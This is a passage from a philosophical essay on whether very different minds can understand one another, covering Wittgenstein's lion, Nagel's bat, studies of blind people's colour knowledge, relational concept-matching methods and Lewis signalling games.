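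The leader and the economist also need some agreement in practice. If the leader sometimes used "rent" to mean wages, or if the economist treated her questions as jokes, he could not work out her view from what she said. They don't need to share all of these habits from the start, because they can adjust them as they go.

Davidson's condition that people interpret an utterance alike after hearing it may be enough for them to understand that one utterance, but mutual understanding also requires some of what they learn in one conversation to carry over to the next. If the gardener and the linguist had to work out again every morning what "ripe" meant, neither could shout an instruction across the greenhouse and expect the other to follow it. Each can learn how the other uses the word, and rely on that, while they still disagree about whether the green tomato is ready to eat.

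## Whether different bodies and senses set a limit

The blind linguist lacks one of the gardener's senses, but both have hands, eat tomatoes and grew up among people. Other pairs of minds have much less in common. Two well-known arguments seem to show that some of them cannot understand each other. One is about a lion's way of living, and the other is about a bat's experience.

### The lion that could talk

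Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, in the 2009 translation), "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it." Critics have answered that lions do communicate, and that people who watch them can learn to read the signs. Schroeder (2018) explains in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* that this objection misses the point, because the lion is only an example of a creature whose behaviour strikes people as alien.

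Readers usually connect Wittgenstein's remark about the lion with the agreement in judgements that he thought communication requires. Suppose a person and a lion both define "danger" as "something likely to cause harm". If the lion counts only wounds as harm, and the person also counts hunger, fear and disgrace, they will disagree about many cases. Defining "harm" would only move the problem to the words in that definition.

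Wittgenstein thought that agreement in judgements belongs to a shared form of life. Hacker notes that this expression occurs only three times in the main part of *Philosophical Investigations*, so interpreters have little text to work from. Hans-Johann Glock explains it as "the intertwining of culture, world-view, and language". Others take it to mean human biology. Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, thinks nobody has to choose, since both natural and learned behaviour help people interpret each other. Wittgenstein imagined an explorer trying to work out which utterances in an unknown language are orders. The explorer can tell only from what people do before and after an utterance, such as obeying or rebelling. If their behaviour had nothing in common with his own, he could not tell an order from a greeting.

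On a strong reading of the lion remark, no understanding is possible without a shared way of life. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker come close to this when they say that a lion's life is too different from ours for any noise it made to count as speech. Glock accepts that a lion could have a language but thinks we could never learn it. Schroeder doubts that Wittgenstein meant either. Supposing that a lion talks would be an odd way to deny that lions could have speech, and Wittgenstein held that noises we could not learn to understand would not be a language.

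Whatever Wittgenstein meant, the strong reading is hard to believe, because if two agents had to share a way of life before they could begin to understand each other, no outsider could ever enter another community. Sandis argues that there must be "points of entrance", and mentions hunger, thirst, the weather and bus timetables as topics for people who are otherwise completely different. The lion shares at least hunger and thirst with us. People even cooperate with honeyguides, wild birds that lead them to bees' nests.

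On a weak reading, we could follow the lion's words but would lack the background to see their point. Sandis gives an example from the cartoon *Futurama*, in which two aliens watch an episode of *Friends* and laugh at all the jokes. Afterwards one asks the other, in English, why Ross, the largest friend, does not simply eat the other five. The aliens know the language and can follow the plot, but they have missed something about friendship that human viewers already know.

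### Hearing what is on the lion's mind

Schroeder reads the remark about the lion as part of Wittgenstein's attack on the idea that to understand someone is to see what is going on inside them. Shortly before it, Wittgenstein describes a traveller in a country with strange traditions who has mastered the language but still doesn't understand the people, and not because he doesn't know what they are saying to themselves. Schroeder takes the lion to illustrate the same point. A male lion that takes over a pride may kill the cubs its predecessor fathered. If it announced, "Now I'm going to kill my predecessor's cubs," we would find its behaviour no less strange.

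But this lion says very little. If it added that the lionesses will mate again sooner once they have no cubs to feed, we would see a reason for the killing, even if it still horrified us. So talking can help if the speaker gives reasons rather than just reporting what it is about to do. In a related note, Wittgenstein says only that we wouldn't *necessarily* understand someone even if he expressed everything within him.

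Understanding someone also takes more than being able to predict them. In a Monty Python sketch that Schroeder discusses, a shop assistant puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". His colleagues know what he will do, but nobody can make sense of it. Schroeder finds in Wittgenstein a more demanding kind of understanding, in which one person can "follow" another and imagine doing the same. This depends on similar tastes and attitudes. Someone who finds a joke childish may know that it is a joke and still be unable to play along.

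This is a real form of closeness, but most understanding does not require it. If it did, nobody appalled by a crime could understand the criminal, however clearly he explained his motives. A lack of affinity does make conversation harder, because each side has to work out things that a more similar partner would see at once. The aliens could learn that people don't eat their friends, but they would probably make other mistakes that nobody had thought to warn them about.

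### What the bat argument limits

The lion's listeners lack a way of life. In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), Nagel considers creatures whose experience differs from ours. His argument runs as follows:

1. A creature has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats are mammals, and we have no more reason to doubt that they have experience than that mice do.
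2. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar. They send out high-pitched shrieks and detect the echoes. No human sense works like this, so we have no reason to think that it feels like anything we can experience or imagine.
3. At present, we can form a conception of an experience only by taking up, at least roughly, the point of view of the creature that has it. To do so we have to use our imagination, which draws on our own experience.
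4. Someone who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic learns what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat. He does not learn what it is like for the bat.
5. So we can have only a schematic conception of the bat's experience. We may suppose that it feels some kind of pain, fear and hunger, and that sonar shows it what lies ahead in three dimensions, but we cannot conceive of the specific character of these experiences.

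Nagel concludes that we cannot form an idea of what the bat's experience is like. He says he is not asking the further question of how we could *know* what it is like. He also takes the bat to suggest that some facts lie beyond human concepts, as he later argued using the example of nine-year-olds.

Nagel allows that the limit is a matter of degree. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane and listening to the echoes. Someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine having a bat's sonar. He adds that even between two people, such understanding is only partial.

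The argument does not limit knowledge of the outside world. Nagel imagines a Martian scientist without vision who can understand lightning and rainbows as physical events, perhaps better than we do, because other senses and instruments can detect their effects. Members of very different species can therefore refer to the same things even if neither knows how those things appear to the other.

### Whether it also limits what the bat can tell us

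Suppose a bat said, "There's a moth behind the beam." A person could look behind the beam and find the moth. He could also understand that the bat believes the moth is there and wants to eat it. The bat locates the moth by echo and the person locates it by sight, but a hearer can understand a speaker without thinking of the object exactly as the speaker does.

A bat's word for a quality of echoes would be harder for a person to understand. Like the blind linguist with "red", the person could learn when to use the word without knowing how the echo sounds to the bat. Nagel would probably say that the person lacked the bat's concept, since he says that the Martian could never understand the human concept of a rainbow. If so, the limit on what experiences the person can conceive of would also limit what they could understand of the bat's speech.

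That follows only if the experience is part of what the word means. Wittgenstein gave a reason to doubt this, which Schroeder illustrates with an example. Two people may both picture an Alsatian when they hear a word, although one takes it to mean "dog" and the other "Alsatian". The picture doesn't settle which of them is right, and many people understand a word without picturing anything. Similarly, no one could work out from an inner image of red whether "red" also applies to dark pink or rust. So the linguist may know what the word means without having such an image.

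Shared experience matters more to understanding someone when the experience is the reason they want something. If a woman who is losing her sight wants to see the sea once more, a friend who has never seen anything can understand that she values this, and may compare it with wanting to hear a particular voice again. But he cannot conceive of seeing the sea as she does, so his understanding of her wish is incomplete in the way Nagel describes.

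### What blind people know about colour

John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds "yellow" but might believe that the word referred to their texture. Researchers can test this with people blind from birth, because no other sense detects colour.

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes earlier research on Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Blind adults know which colours are close to each other, and *Consensus Paper* reports that they also know the colours form a circle. These relations may be enough to match one person's colour words with another's.

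Blind and sighted people also share many associations with colours. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis asked 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, all speakers of New Zealand English, to rate nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, Van Paridon and Lupyan reanalysed the ratings and found the two groups' answers very similar. Blind participants agreed less with one another than sighted participants did, with a correlation within the group of 0.35 compared with 0.49 (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none). In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found that people blind from an early age also think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

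People could pick up these associations from ordinary talk without anyone explaining them. Van Paridon and Lupyan trained a program on a large collection of fiction to learn which words occur in similar contexts. Its associations predicted the ratings of both groups. The predictions hardly changed when the researchers removed every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales. They became much weaker when the researchers removed sentences with linking words, such as "ice" for blue and cold. The amount of text removed cannot explain this, because those sentences made up 31 per cent of the text, and removing a different 80 per cent weakened the predictions less. A learner may connect blue with cold because both words occur near "ice", without hearing anyone say that blue is cold.

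### Elephants with fur and sharks with scales

Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, with another 35 sighted people for comparison. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles, using an index that rises when people use the same few words.

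| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which is the easiest to describe, but they did worst on it. Thirty per cent of blind participants said that elephants have fur, as most mammals do, while nearly all sighted participants said that elephants have skin. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes gave more accurate answers than sight. More than half of the blind participants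 correctly said that sharks have scales, as other fish do, while most sighted participants said skin. Sharks' scales are too fine to see easily.

The results do not rule out Locke's explanation that blind people find colours harder to remember because they have never experienced any. Another possibility is that sighted people seldom mention the usual colours of animals. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in the title of a reply that *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. However, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, reports that a version of GPT-4 trained only on text correctly gives brown as the colour of aardvarks. The information can therefore be learned from enough text, but no person reads nearly as much as GPT-4 was trained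 on.

### Knowing why things have their colours

Later studies asked questions about colour that participants could reason about. Work described by the National Eye Institute (2021) found that people born blind know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and understand why. According to Barratt, their inferences about entirely new objects also closely resemble those of sighted people.

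Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, bright colours would be useful on one object but useless or distracting on the other. Blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave higher estimates for the objects on which bright colours are useful, and by about the same amount, but their explanations differed. One sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention.

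The blind participant gives a reason for the colours, while the sighted participant only reports them. So by the usual test of understanding, whether someone can say what would be different under other conditions, people can understand a good deal about colour without sight. But lack of sight does make them less likely to use colour when they compare things. In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, blind and sighted people's similarity judgements of common objects correlated above 0.88, but the blind participants gave less weight to colour, even those who could name the objects' colours correctly.

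### Where the brain stores colour knowledge

Brain scans show that two people can know the same fact about colour in partly different ways. Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, compared colour knowledge in sighted people and people blind from birth or early childhood. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023) summarise the findings in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*. The posterior fusiform gyrus, part of the visual system, represented the colours of objects only in sighted people, while a region towards the front of the temporal lobe did so in both groups.

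A later study, *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025), suggests that sighted people's visual store of colour knowledge itself depends on language, so it would be too simple to treat that store as the real knowledge and the verbal one as a copy. As Neuroscience News reports in *Color Knowledge Tied to Language-Visual Brain Circuitry*, the researchers compared 33 stroke patients with 35 other people. Those with stronger connections between the language and visual regions had clearer representations of object colours in the visual region and did better on questions about the colours of things.

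These differences in storage do not show that blind people fail to understand colour words. Just as one person can know Manhattan from a map and another from spoken directions, different brains can store the same fact about a rose in different ways. The scans give Nagel some support, because the region that only sighted people use relies on their experience of seeing colours, though the scans cannot show what that experience is like.

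### Different senses in a shared life

Blind people grow up in the same families as sighted people, live in the same communities and speak the same language, so the studies test what happens when senses differ and nearly everything else stays the same. Wittgenstein's traveller, by contrast, shares the senses of the people around him but not their traditions. He may know the colour of everything in the market and still not understand why a joke about it caused offence.

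A blind child learns about colour from a language that sighted people have used for thousands of years, and can ask them about it. Nobody has yet put a bat's echoes into words, so the first person to talk with a bat would have to develop a vocabulary with it, starting with things they can both detect, such as moths and beams.

Even two people who share a language can misjudge what the other has learned from it. Hauptman and colleagues cite a study in which every sighted participant said that bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did. If a sighted woman tells a blind friend that her new curtains are the colour of bananas, she can count on him to know that bananas are all one colour, but she may have to tell him that the colour is yellow.

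## Matching concepts by their relations to one another

Blind and sighted people can agree that red is closer to orange than to green, even though their experiences differ. An interpreter could perhaps use such relations to match concepts between very different minds. If one of a bat's concepts relates to its other concepts the way one of a person's concepts relates to the rest, the two might correspond. The interpreter could then build a fixed mapping without comparing experiences or pointing at anything.

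### A place in a web

The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held that concepts get their content by contrast with their neighbours. "Mutton" does not apply to live sheep, because English has "sheep", or to cooked pig, because it has "pork". If English lost "mutton", neighbouring words would take over its meaning. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, call this a "conceptual web" account of meaning.

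Other theorists think concepts also need a connection to the world. Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum were more optimistic about using the relations between concepts. They thought that if someone renamed every term in an enormous database G001, G002 and so on, we could work out the original names from what we know about the world, and that this would get easier as the database grew.

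The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that if the content of a concept depends on its relations to all the others in a conceptual web, two people with different beliefs never have the same concept. He also argued that it doesn't help to say their concepts are similar. For example, two people might have similar concepts of George Washington because they share many beliefs about him. If they literally share those beliefs, the theory still relies on identical contents. If their beliefs are only similar, the theory explains similarity of content by assuming it.

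Goldstone and Rogosky argue that two concepts can correspond without being identical, if they play equivalent roles in their respective systems. Correspondence is stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may resemble Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two do not correspond, because John's concept of a crocodile matches hers better.

### Whether two minds need the same axes

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed treating concepts as positions in a space where each axis is a property. In a space for faces, one axis might be the width of the nose, and faces that look alike would lie close together. Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this method only compares concepts within a single space. To compare concepts across two people's spaces, we would have to know that the axes mean the same thing in both, which raises the problem of identical content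 again.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, compare two people's concepts of Nebraska. One thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's semantic space therefore has an axis that the second's lacks, and Churchland's proposal does not specify how similar that makes their concepts.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argue that it is enough to compare the distances between points, without comparing the axes. They present the same stimuli to two systems, measure the distance between every two stimuli in each system's space, and correlate the two lists of distances. Rotating a space or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the result, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

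Laakso and Cottrell tried this on artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. The networks learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some received readings of the light at twelve wavelengths, in one of three numerical codes. Others received only the sample's position in a list ordered by colour. Laakso and Cottrell compare the codes to the senses of different species. Distances in networks trained on different codes for the readings correlated above 0.8. In a second experiment, they varied the number of internal units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the others, networks trained on the same code had an average correlation of 0.93.

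Networks of different sizes can develop much the same structure. The evidence about different senses is weaker because the three codes for the readings already correlated with one another at about 0.6 to nearly 1. In the second experiment, networks trained on readings and networks trained on list positions correlated at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mainly to shorter training. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which may have made their structures more alike.

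Churchland called the method "a decisive answer" to the objection. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. Each axis of a neural space stands for the activity of one neuron, while each axis of a semantic space stands for a property that the thinker represents, such as hardness. Two brains could have similar patterns of activity without having thoughts with similar contents, so Churchland needed a further argument that similar activity implies similar content.

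Neuroscientists began comparing distances because it is hard to tell which unit in a model corresponds to which channel in a brain recording. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) gave the method its current name. But Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that the method can mislead researchers about mechanism when they compare complex systems such as brains and neural networks.

Fodor and Lepore are right that similar brain states need not have similar contents, but researchers can also measure distances between concepts by asking people how alike two things are. This method does not require common axes, but it does require people to judge similarity in the same respect. If one person compares foods by taste and another by price, their similarity judgments will not match, even if they have the same concepts of the foods.

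### A score that needs common axes

Some recent work is still open to Fodor and Lepore's original objection. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Interpretation as Linear Transformation*, represents each agent's values as the axes of a space, and a concept as a vector, a list of numbers with one for each axis. In one example, agents A and B consider starting a non-profit tech school. A's axes stand for autonomy, recognition and wealth, and A represents the school as (1.1, 0.48, 0). B represents it as (1.08, 0.14, 0.15). Amornbunchornvej measures their mutual understanding by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

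cos θ = (1.1 × 1.08 + 0.48 × 0.14 + 0 × 0.15) / (1.20 × 1.10) ≈ 0.95

The paper gives a cosine of 0.96. The calculation multiplies A's first number by B's first number, which makes sense only if both numbers measure autonomy. Suppose B's first axis stands for recognition and its second for autonomy. Putting B's axes in the same order as A's changes B's vector to (0.14, 1.08, 0.15) and lowers the cosine to 0.51. The distances between B's own concepts stay the same, so Laakso and Cottrell's method would give the same result with either order.

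Amornbunchornvej suggests that people come to share axes by working together, as two engineers might when designing a bridge. If so, the score may be useful within a profession. For agents with different cognitive architectures, however, someone would first have to show that the axes match.

### Finding the right pairing

Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare because they had given both networks the same colours. An interpreter who doesn't know which concepts correspond has a harder task.

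Suppose a bat has words for four insects, and a person wants to pair them with her own four words, which we can number 1 to 4. She knows only how different the bat considers each pair of insects to be. To keep the example simple, suppose that she and the bat judge the differences exactly alike. Here are two possible sets of distances:

| Pair of insects | Uneven distances | Symmetrical distances |
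|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the words. With the uneven distances, she can find the right one as follows:

1. Only two of the bat's words are a distance of 1 apart, so they must stand for insects 1 and 2, in some order.
2. The two words that are 2 apart must stand for insects 3 and 4, in some order.
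3. The two words that are 3 apart must stand for insects 2 and 3. One of them is in the pair from step 1, so it stands for insect 2, and the other stands for insect 3.
4. The two remaining words stand for insects 1 and 4.

Only this pairing preserves all the distances. With the symmetrical distances, eight pairings do, because she can swap insects 1 and 2, swap 3 and 4, or exchange the first two with the last two without changing any distance. If she then hears the bat use a word while it chases insect 1, she can identify that word and the word for insect 2. Two pairings remain, and a similar observation of insect 3 or 4 would settle which is right.

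Real judgements never agree exactly, so an interpreter has to look for the pairing that fits best. One way to do this is to minimise a quantity called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

GW = min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between concepts i and j in one mind, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between concepts k and l in the other. Γᵢₖ is the weight given to pairing i with k, and every concept has the same total weight to divide among its possible partners. The sum covers every choice of i, j, k and l, and each mismatch between Dᵢⱼ and D′ₖₗ adds to it in proportion to how strongly Γ pairs i with k and j with l. The best Γ minimizes the sum.

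In the uneven example, the right pairing gives a total of 0 if each concept puts a weight of 1 on its partner. Swapping insects 3 and 4 gives 2 × (1 + 1 + 2.25 + 2.25) = 13. The factor of 2 is there because the sum counts each pair of insects in both orders.

With four concepts, a person can check every pairing by hand, but with 93, the number of pairings has 145 digits. Programs therefore start from many random guesses and improve each one step by step, though they may still miss the best pairing.

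### How the number of concepts matters

In simulations with a program called ABSURDIST, Goldstone and Rogosky found that having more concepts made matching easier, even though it created more ways to go wrong. They scattered points at random on a plane to represent one person's concepts, then shifted each point slightly to represent another person's. ABSURDIST gives every possible pairing a strength between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5. A pairing grows stronger if its two concepts have similar distances to other concepts that the program is also starting to pair, and weaker as rival pairings of the same concepts gain strength.

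With random shifts of 0.3 per cent, the program matched all the concepts correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three concepts, 74 per cent of those with five, and 92 per cent of those with fifteen. Each additional concept provides another distance for telling the others apart. With shifts of 0.6 per cent, the success rate for fifteen concepts fell to 17 per cent. That is still far better than chance, but two people's concepts may well differ by more than these tiny shifts.

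For fifteen concepts with shifts of 0.6 per cent, ABSURDIST paired 31 per cent correctly on its own. When Goldstone and Rogosky gave it one correct pairing at the start, the figure rose far above 35.6 per cent, the most it could have reached if the help had been limited to that pair. The program also did better when it used both the relations between concepts and direct similarities between the points, such as similar size and brightness, than when it used only one of them.

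In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Roads and Love studied concepts that programs had learned from text, images and sound. They paired the text concepts with the image concepts in many ways, from nearly all wrong to fully correct, and checked whether more accurate pairings also better preserved the similarities between concepts. The correlation between the two was 0.16 with ten concepts, 0.67 with thirty, 0.96 with a hundred and 0.98 with three hundred.

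A wrong pairing can still fit better than the right one. If the word "fox" happened to occur in contexts where one would expect "rabbit", the best fit might pair it with pictures of rabbits. However, confusing two concepts from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, worsened the fit by 0.16 per cent on average, compared with 1.31 per cent for concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin. An interpreter who relied on fit alone would therefore be more likely to confuse a pear with an apple than with a violin.

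Roads and Love also found that small sets of words children learn early were easier to align than random sets of the same size. Their results show that the relations contain enough information to identify most concepts, but not that a child can find the right pairing among so many possible pairings. Most of their systems came from data that people had annotated, so human concepts may have shaped the image and sound systems.

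### Matching colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) applied the Gromov-Wasserstein method to judgements of colour in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness to rate how different two colours looked, using pairs drawn from a set of 93. They also collected ratings from the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received the colours only as the codes that web pages use. For comparison, they calculated the distances between colours in RGB and LAB, two standard mathematical descriptions of colour. The method then matched each set of colours with that of the people with typical vision, without any labels showing which colours were the same.

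| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would match about 1.1 per cent of the colours. LAB's correlation is almost as high as GPT-4's, but the program could match hardly any of LAB's colours. A high correlation may mean only that two systems agree on broad groups, such as reds and blues, but not on individual shades. Laakso and Cottrell's method has this weakness.

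GPT-4 evidently learned a great deal about how people compare colours, or at least how English speakers do, since it probably trained on their language. But Kawakita and colleagues compared its ratings with the average ratings of hundreds of people, who may differ from one another. They also note that similar ratings do not show that its internal representations of colour resemble people's.

The result for people with colour blindness casts doubt on whether understanding requires structural matching. The program could match almost none of their colours with those of people with typical vision, yet the two groups talk about colours every day, usually without trouble. They can point at things and ask each other questions, and they seldom need to distinguish 93 shades. GPT-4 does far better on the structural test than people with colour blindness, but that doesn't make it better at understanding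 a colleague who asks for the red folder.

### Whether neural networks converge

If all capable systems came to organise concepts in the same way, structural matching would work between them whatever their architectures. Huh and colleagues proposed a similar convergence in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that neural networks converge on one representation of the world as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that they tested this by checking whether different networks place similar items close together.

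Later studies questioned how closely the networks agree. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why large networks can seem more alike than they are. Networks with more dimensions can score higher on many similarity measures by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high best score by chance.

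To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled items produced. The trend towards similarity across the whole space then largely disappeared. But networks trained on pictures still matched networks trained on text in which items were neighbours, though not in how close those neighbours were. Chance has little effect on the comparison of neighbours. With 1,001 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network overlap with its ten nearest in an unrelated network by an average of 1 per cent, however many dimensions the networks have.

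Researchers have not settled the matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) reports that networks agree on relations that connect the whole set of items, not just on neighbours. However, the convergence weakens when the test requires closer agreement about distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend, and conclude that the networks may still be converging across the whole space.

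The Gromov-Wasserstein method requires the distances between concepts to be similar in both networks, and the evidence for convergence is weakest for distances. If the two networks only have the same concepts close to each other, an interpreter may be able to match groups of related concepts but not each concept within them.

### What a correct match leaves out

Goldstone and Rogosky point out that even if every concept is paired correctly, an interpreter cannot learn from the pairings what any of the concepts mean. ABSURDIST can pair Joan's concept of a mushroom with John's without indicating that either has anything to do with mushrooms. Two sets of concepts can even match when they are about different things. Liu and Lupyan, in *Cross-domain semantic alignment*, found that people align doctors with pianos and nurses with violins.

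Matching concepts by their relations also leaves Quine's problem partly unsolved. It may help the linguist decide whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or the colour of its fur, since the two concepts relate differently to other concepts. But undetached rabbit parts resemble undetached hare parts much as rabbits resemble hares, so "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" both fit the pattern.

An interpreter who knows what a speaker's concepts are about may still miss the speaker's point. A bat that says its word for "moth" might be reporting a moth, asking for one or warning another bat away from its own. Ava and Mia presumably had matching concepts of a job and of boredom, but Mia replied "Noted" without examining Ava's reasons.

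Some concepts have no counterpart in the other mind. Goldstone and Rogosky imagine that Joan and John both have concepts of mushrooms, fungi and spores, but only Joan has a concept of truffles and only John has one of morels. In a simulation of this case, ABSURDIST paired the three shared concepts and left the other two unmatched. That is better than forcing a false match, but John still does not know what a truffle is. In Amornbunchornvej's model, a concept is lost in communication if the listener has no axis for anything in it. For example, a listener who gives no weight to creativity sees no value in a purely creative work. To understand the speaker, the listener would have to acquire the missing axis, perhaps through shared work. John could learn his missing concept more simply, by having Joan show him a truffle.

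A match also goes out of date when people change how they use a word. If the gardener starts to call soft green tomatoes "ripe", a mapping based on last year's judgements will still pair her word with the concept of a soft red tomato. An interpreter would first have to notice the change. He could then collect new judgements and recalculate the match, but for 93 concepts he would need more than four thousand comparisons. The new match would show that "ripe" had moved closer to "green", but not whether the gardener had learned something about tomatoes or given the word a new meaning.

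The picking machine has too few signals for structural matching to help. If it had one display for "ripe" and another for "unripe", the only distance to match would be the one between them, and both ways of pairing the displays with the gardener's words would preserve it. She could find out which display means "ripe" only by watching what the machine does with the tomatoes.

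## Coordinating by convention

If the picking machine has only two displays, either could stand for ripe tomatoes, as long as the machine and whoever reads it use the same pairing. David Lewis called such an arrangement a convention. The parties follow it because they expect each other to, and a different arrangement would have worked just as well. Davidson denied that communication depends on conventions, but agents that share nothing else can use them to coordinate. In 1969 Lewis described a game that shows how.

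### Two lamps and two codes

Suppose the picking machine presses a tomato and lights either a blue lamp or a white one. A second machine, the sorter, detects the lamps but not the tomato, and sends the tomato to the shop or a shelf. Soft tomatoes should go to the shop and firm ones to the shelf, and the two kinds are equally common. Lewis's simplest game has this form, with two states of the world, two signals, two acts and one right act for each state. Both players score 1 if the act is right and 0 if it is wrong.

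Two codes, which Lewis called signalling systems, work perfectly. In the first, the picking machine lights the blue lamp for soft tomatoes, and the sorter sends a tomato to the shop when the lamp is blue. The second reverses the lamps. The table gives the average points per tomato.

| | Sorter uses first code | Sorter uses second code | Sorter ignores lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking machine uses first code | 1 | 0 | ½ |
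| Picking machine uses second code | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Picking machine lights lamps at random | ½ | ½ | ½ |

If both machines use the same code, they are right about every tomato, so they average (½ × 1) + (½ × 1) = 1. If the lamps carry no information, the sorter sends the same proportion p of each kind to the shop. It is right about soft tomatoes with probability p and about firm ones with probability 1 − p, so the average is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. If the machines use opposite codes, every tomato goes to the wrong place.

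In that last case, the lamp shows exactly which tomatoes are soft, but the sorter would do better to ignore it. So a signal can carry all the information a receiver needs and still mislead the receiver every time.

### Learning a code without a model of the partner

Conventions in Lewis's sense require common knowledge, but much simpler agents can reach a signalling system by trial and error. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, analyse a method that, applied to the two machines, works as follows:

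1. The picking machine has one urn for soft tomatoes and one for firm ones. Each starts with a blue ball and a white ball.
2. The sorter has one urn for the blue lamp and one for the white lamp. Each starts with a "shop" ball and a "shelf" ball.
3. The picking machine draws a ball from the urn for the tomato's state and lights the lamp of that colour. The sorter draws a ball from the urn for that lamp and does what the ball says.
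4. Both put their balls back. If the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn. If it was wrong, the urns stay as they were.

Suppose the first tomato is soft, the white lamp comes on, and the sorter sends the tomato to the shop. The picking machine now has two white balls and one blue in its urn for soft tomatoes, and the sorter has two "shop" balls and one "shelf" ball in its urn for the white lamp. They will get the next soft tomato right with probability (⅔ × ⅔) + (⅓ × ½), or about 61 per cent. Their chance with a firm tomato falls to (½ × ½) + (½ × ⅓), or about 42 per cent, because the sorter is now more likely to choose the shop when the white lamp comes on. Their average chance of success has risen only from 50 to 51.4 per cent.

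Argiento and colleagues prove that, as these small gains add up, the proportion of successes approaches 100 per cent, and that the agents reach each of the two codes with probability ½. The game also has what they call "babbling" equilibria, in which the sender signals at random and the receiver ignores the signals, so neither can gain by changing alone. The learners do not get stuck in these equilibria, because a slight bias towards either code tends to grow.

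The sorter's urns record only which acts have succeeded after which lamp. The sorter has no representation of the picking machine or what it detects. The opposite code would have served the two machines equally well, but they do not have a convention in Lewis's full sense because neither expects anything of the other.

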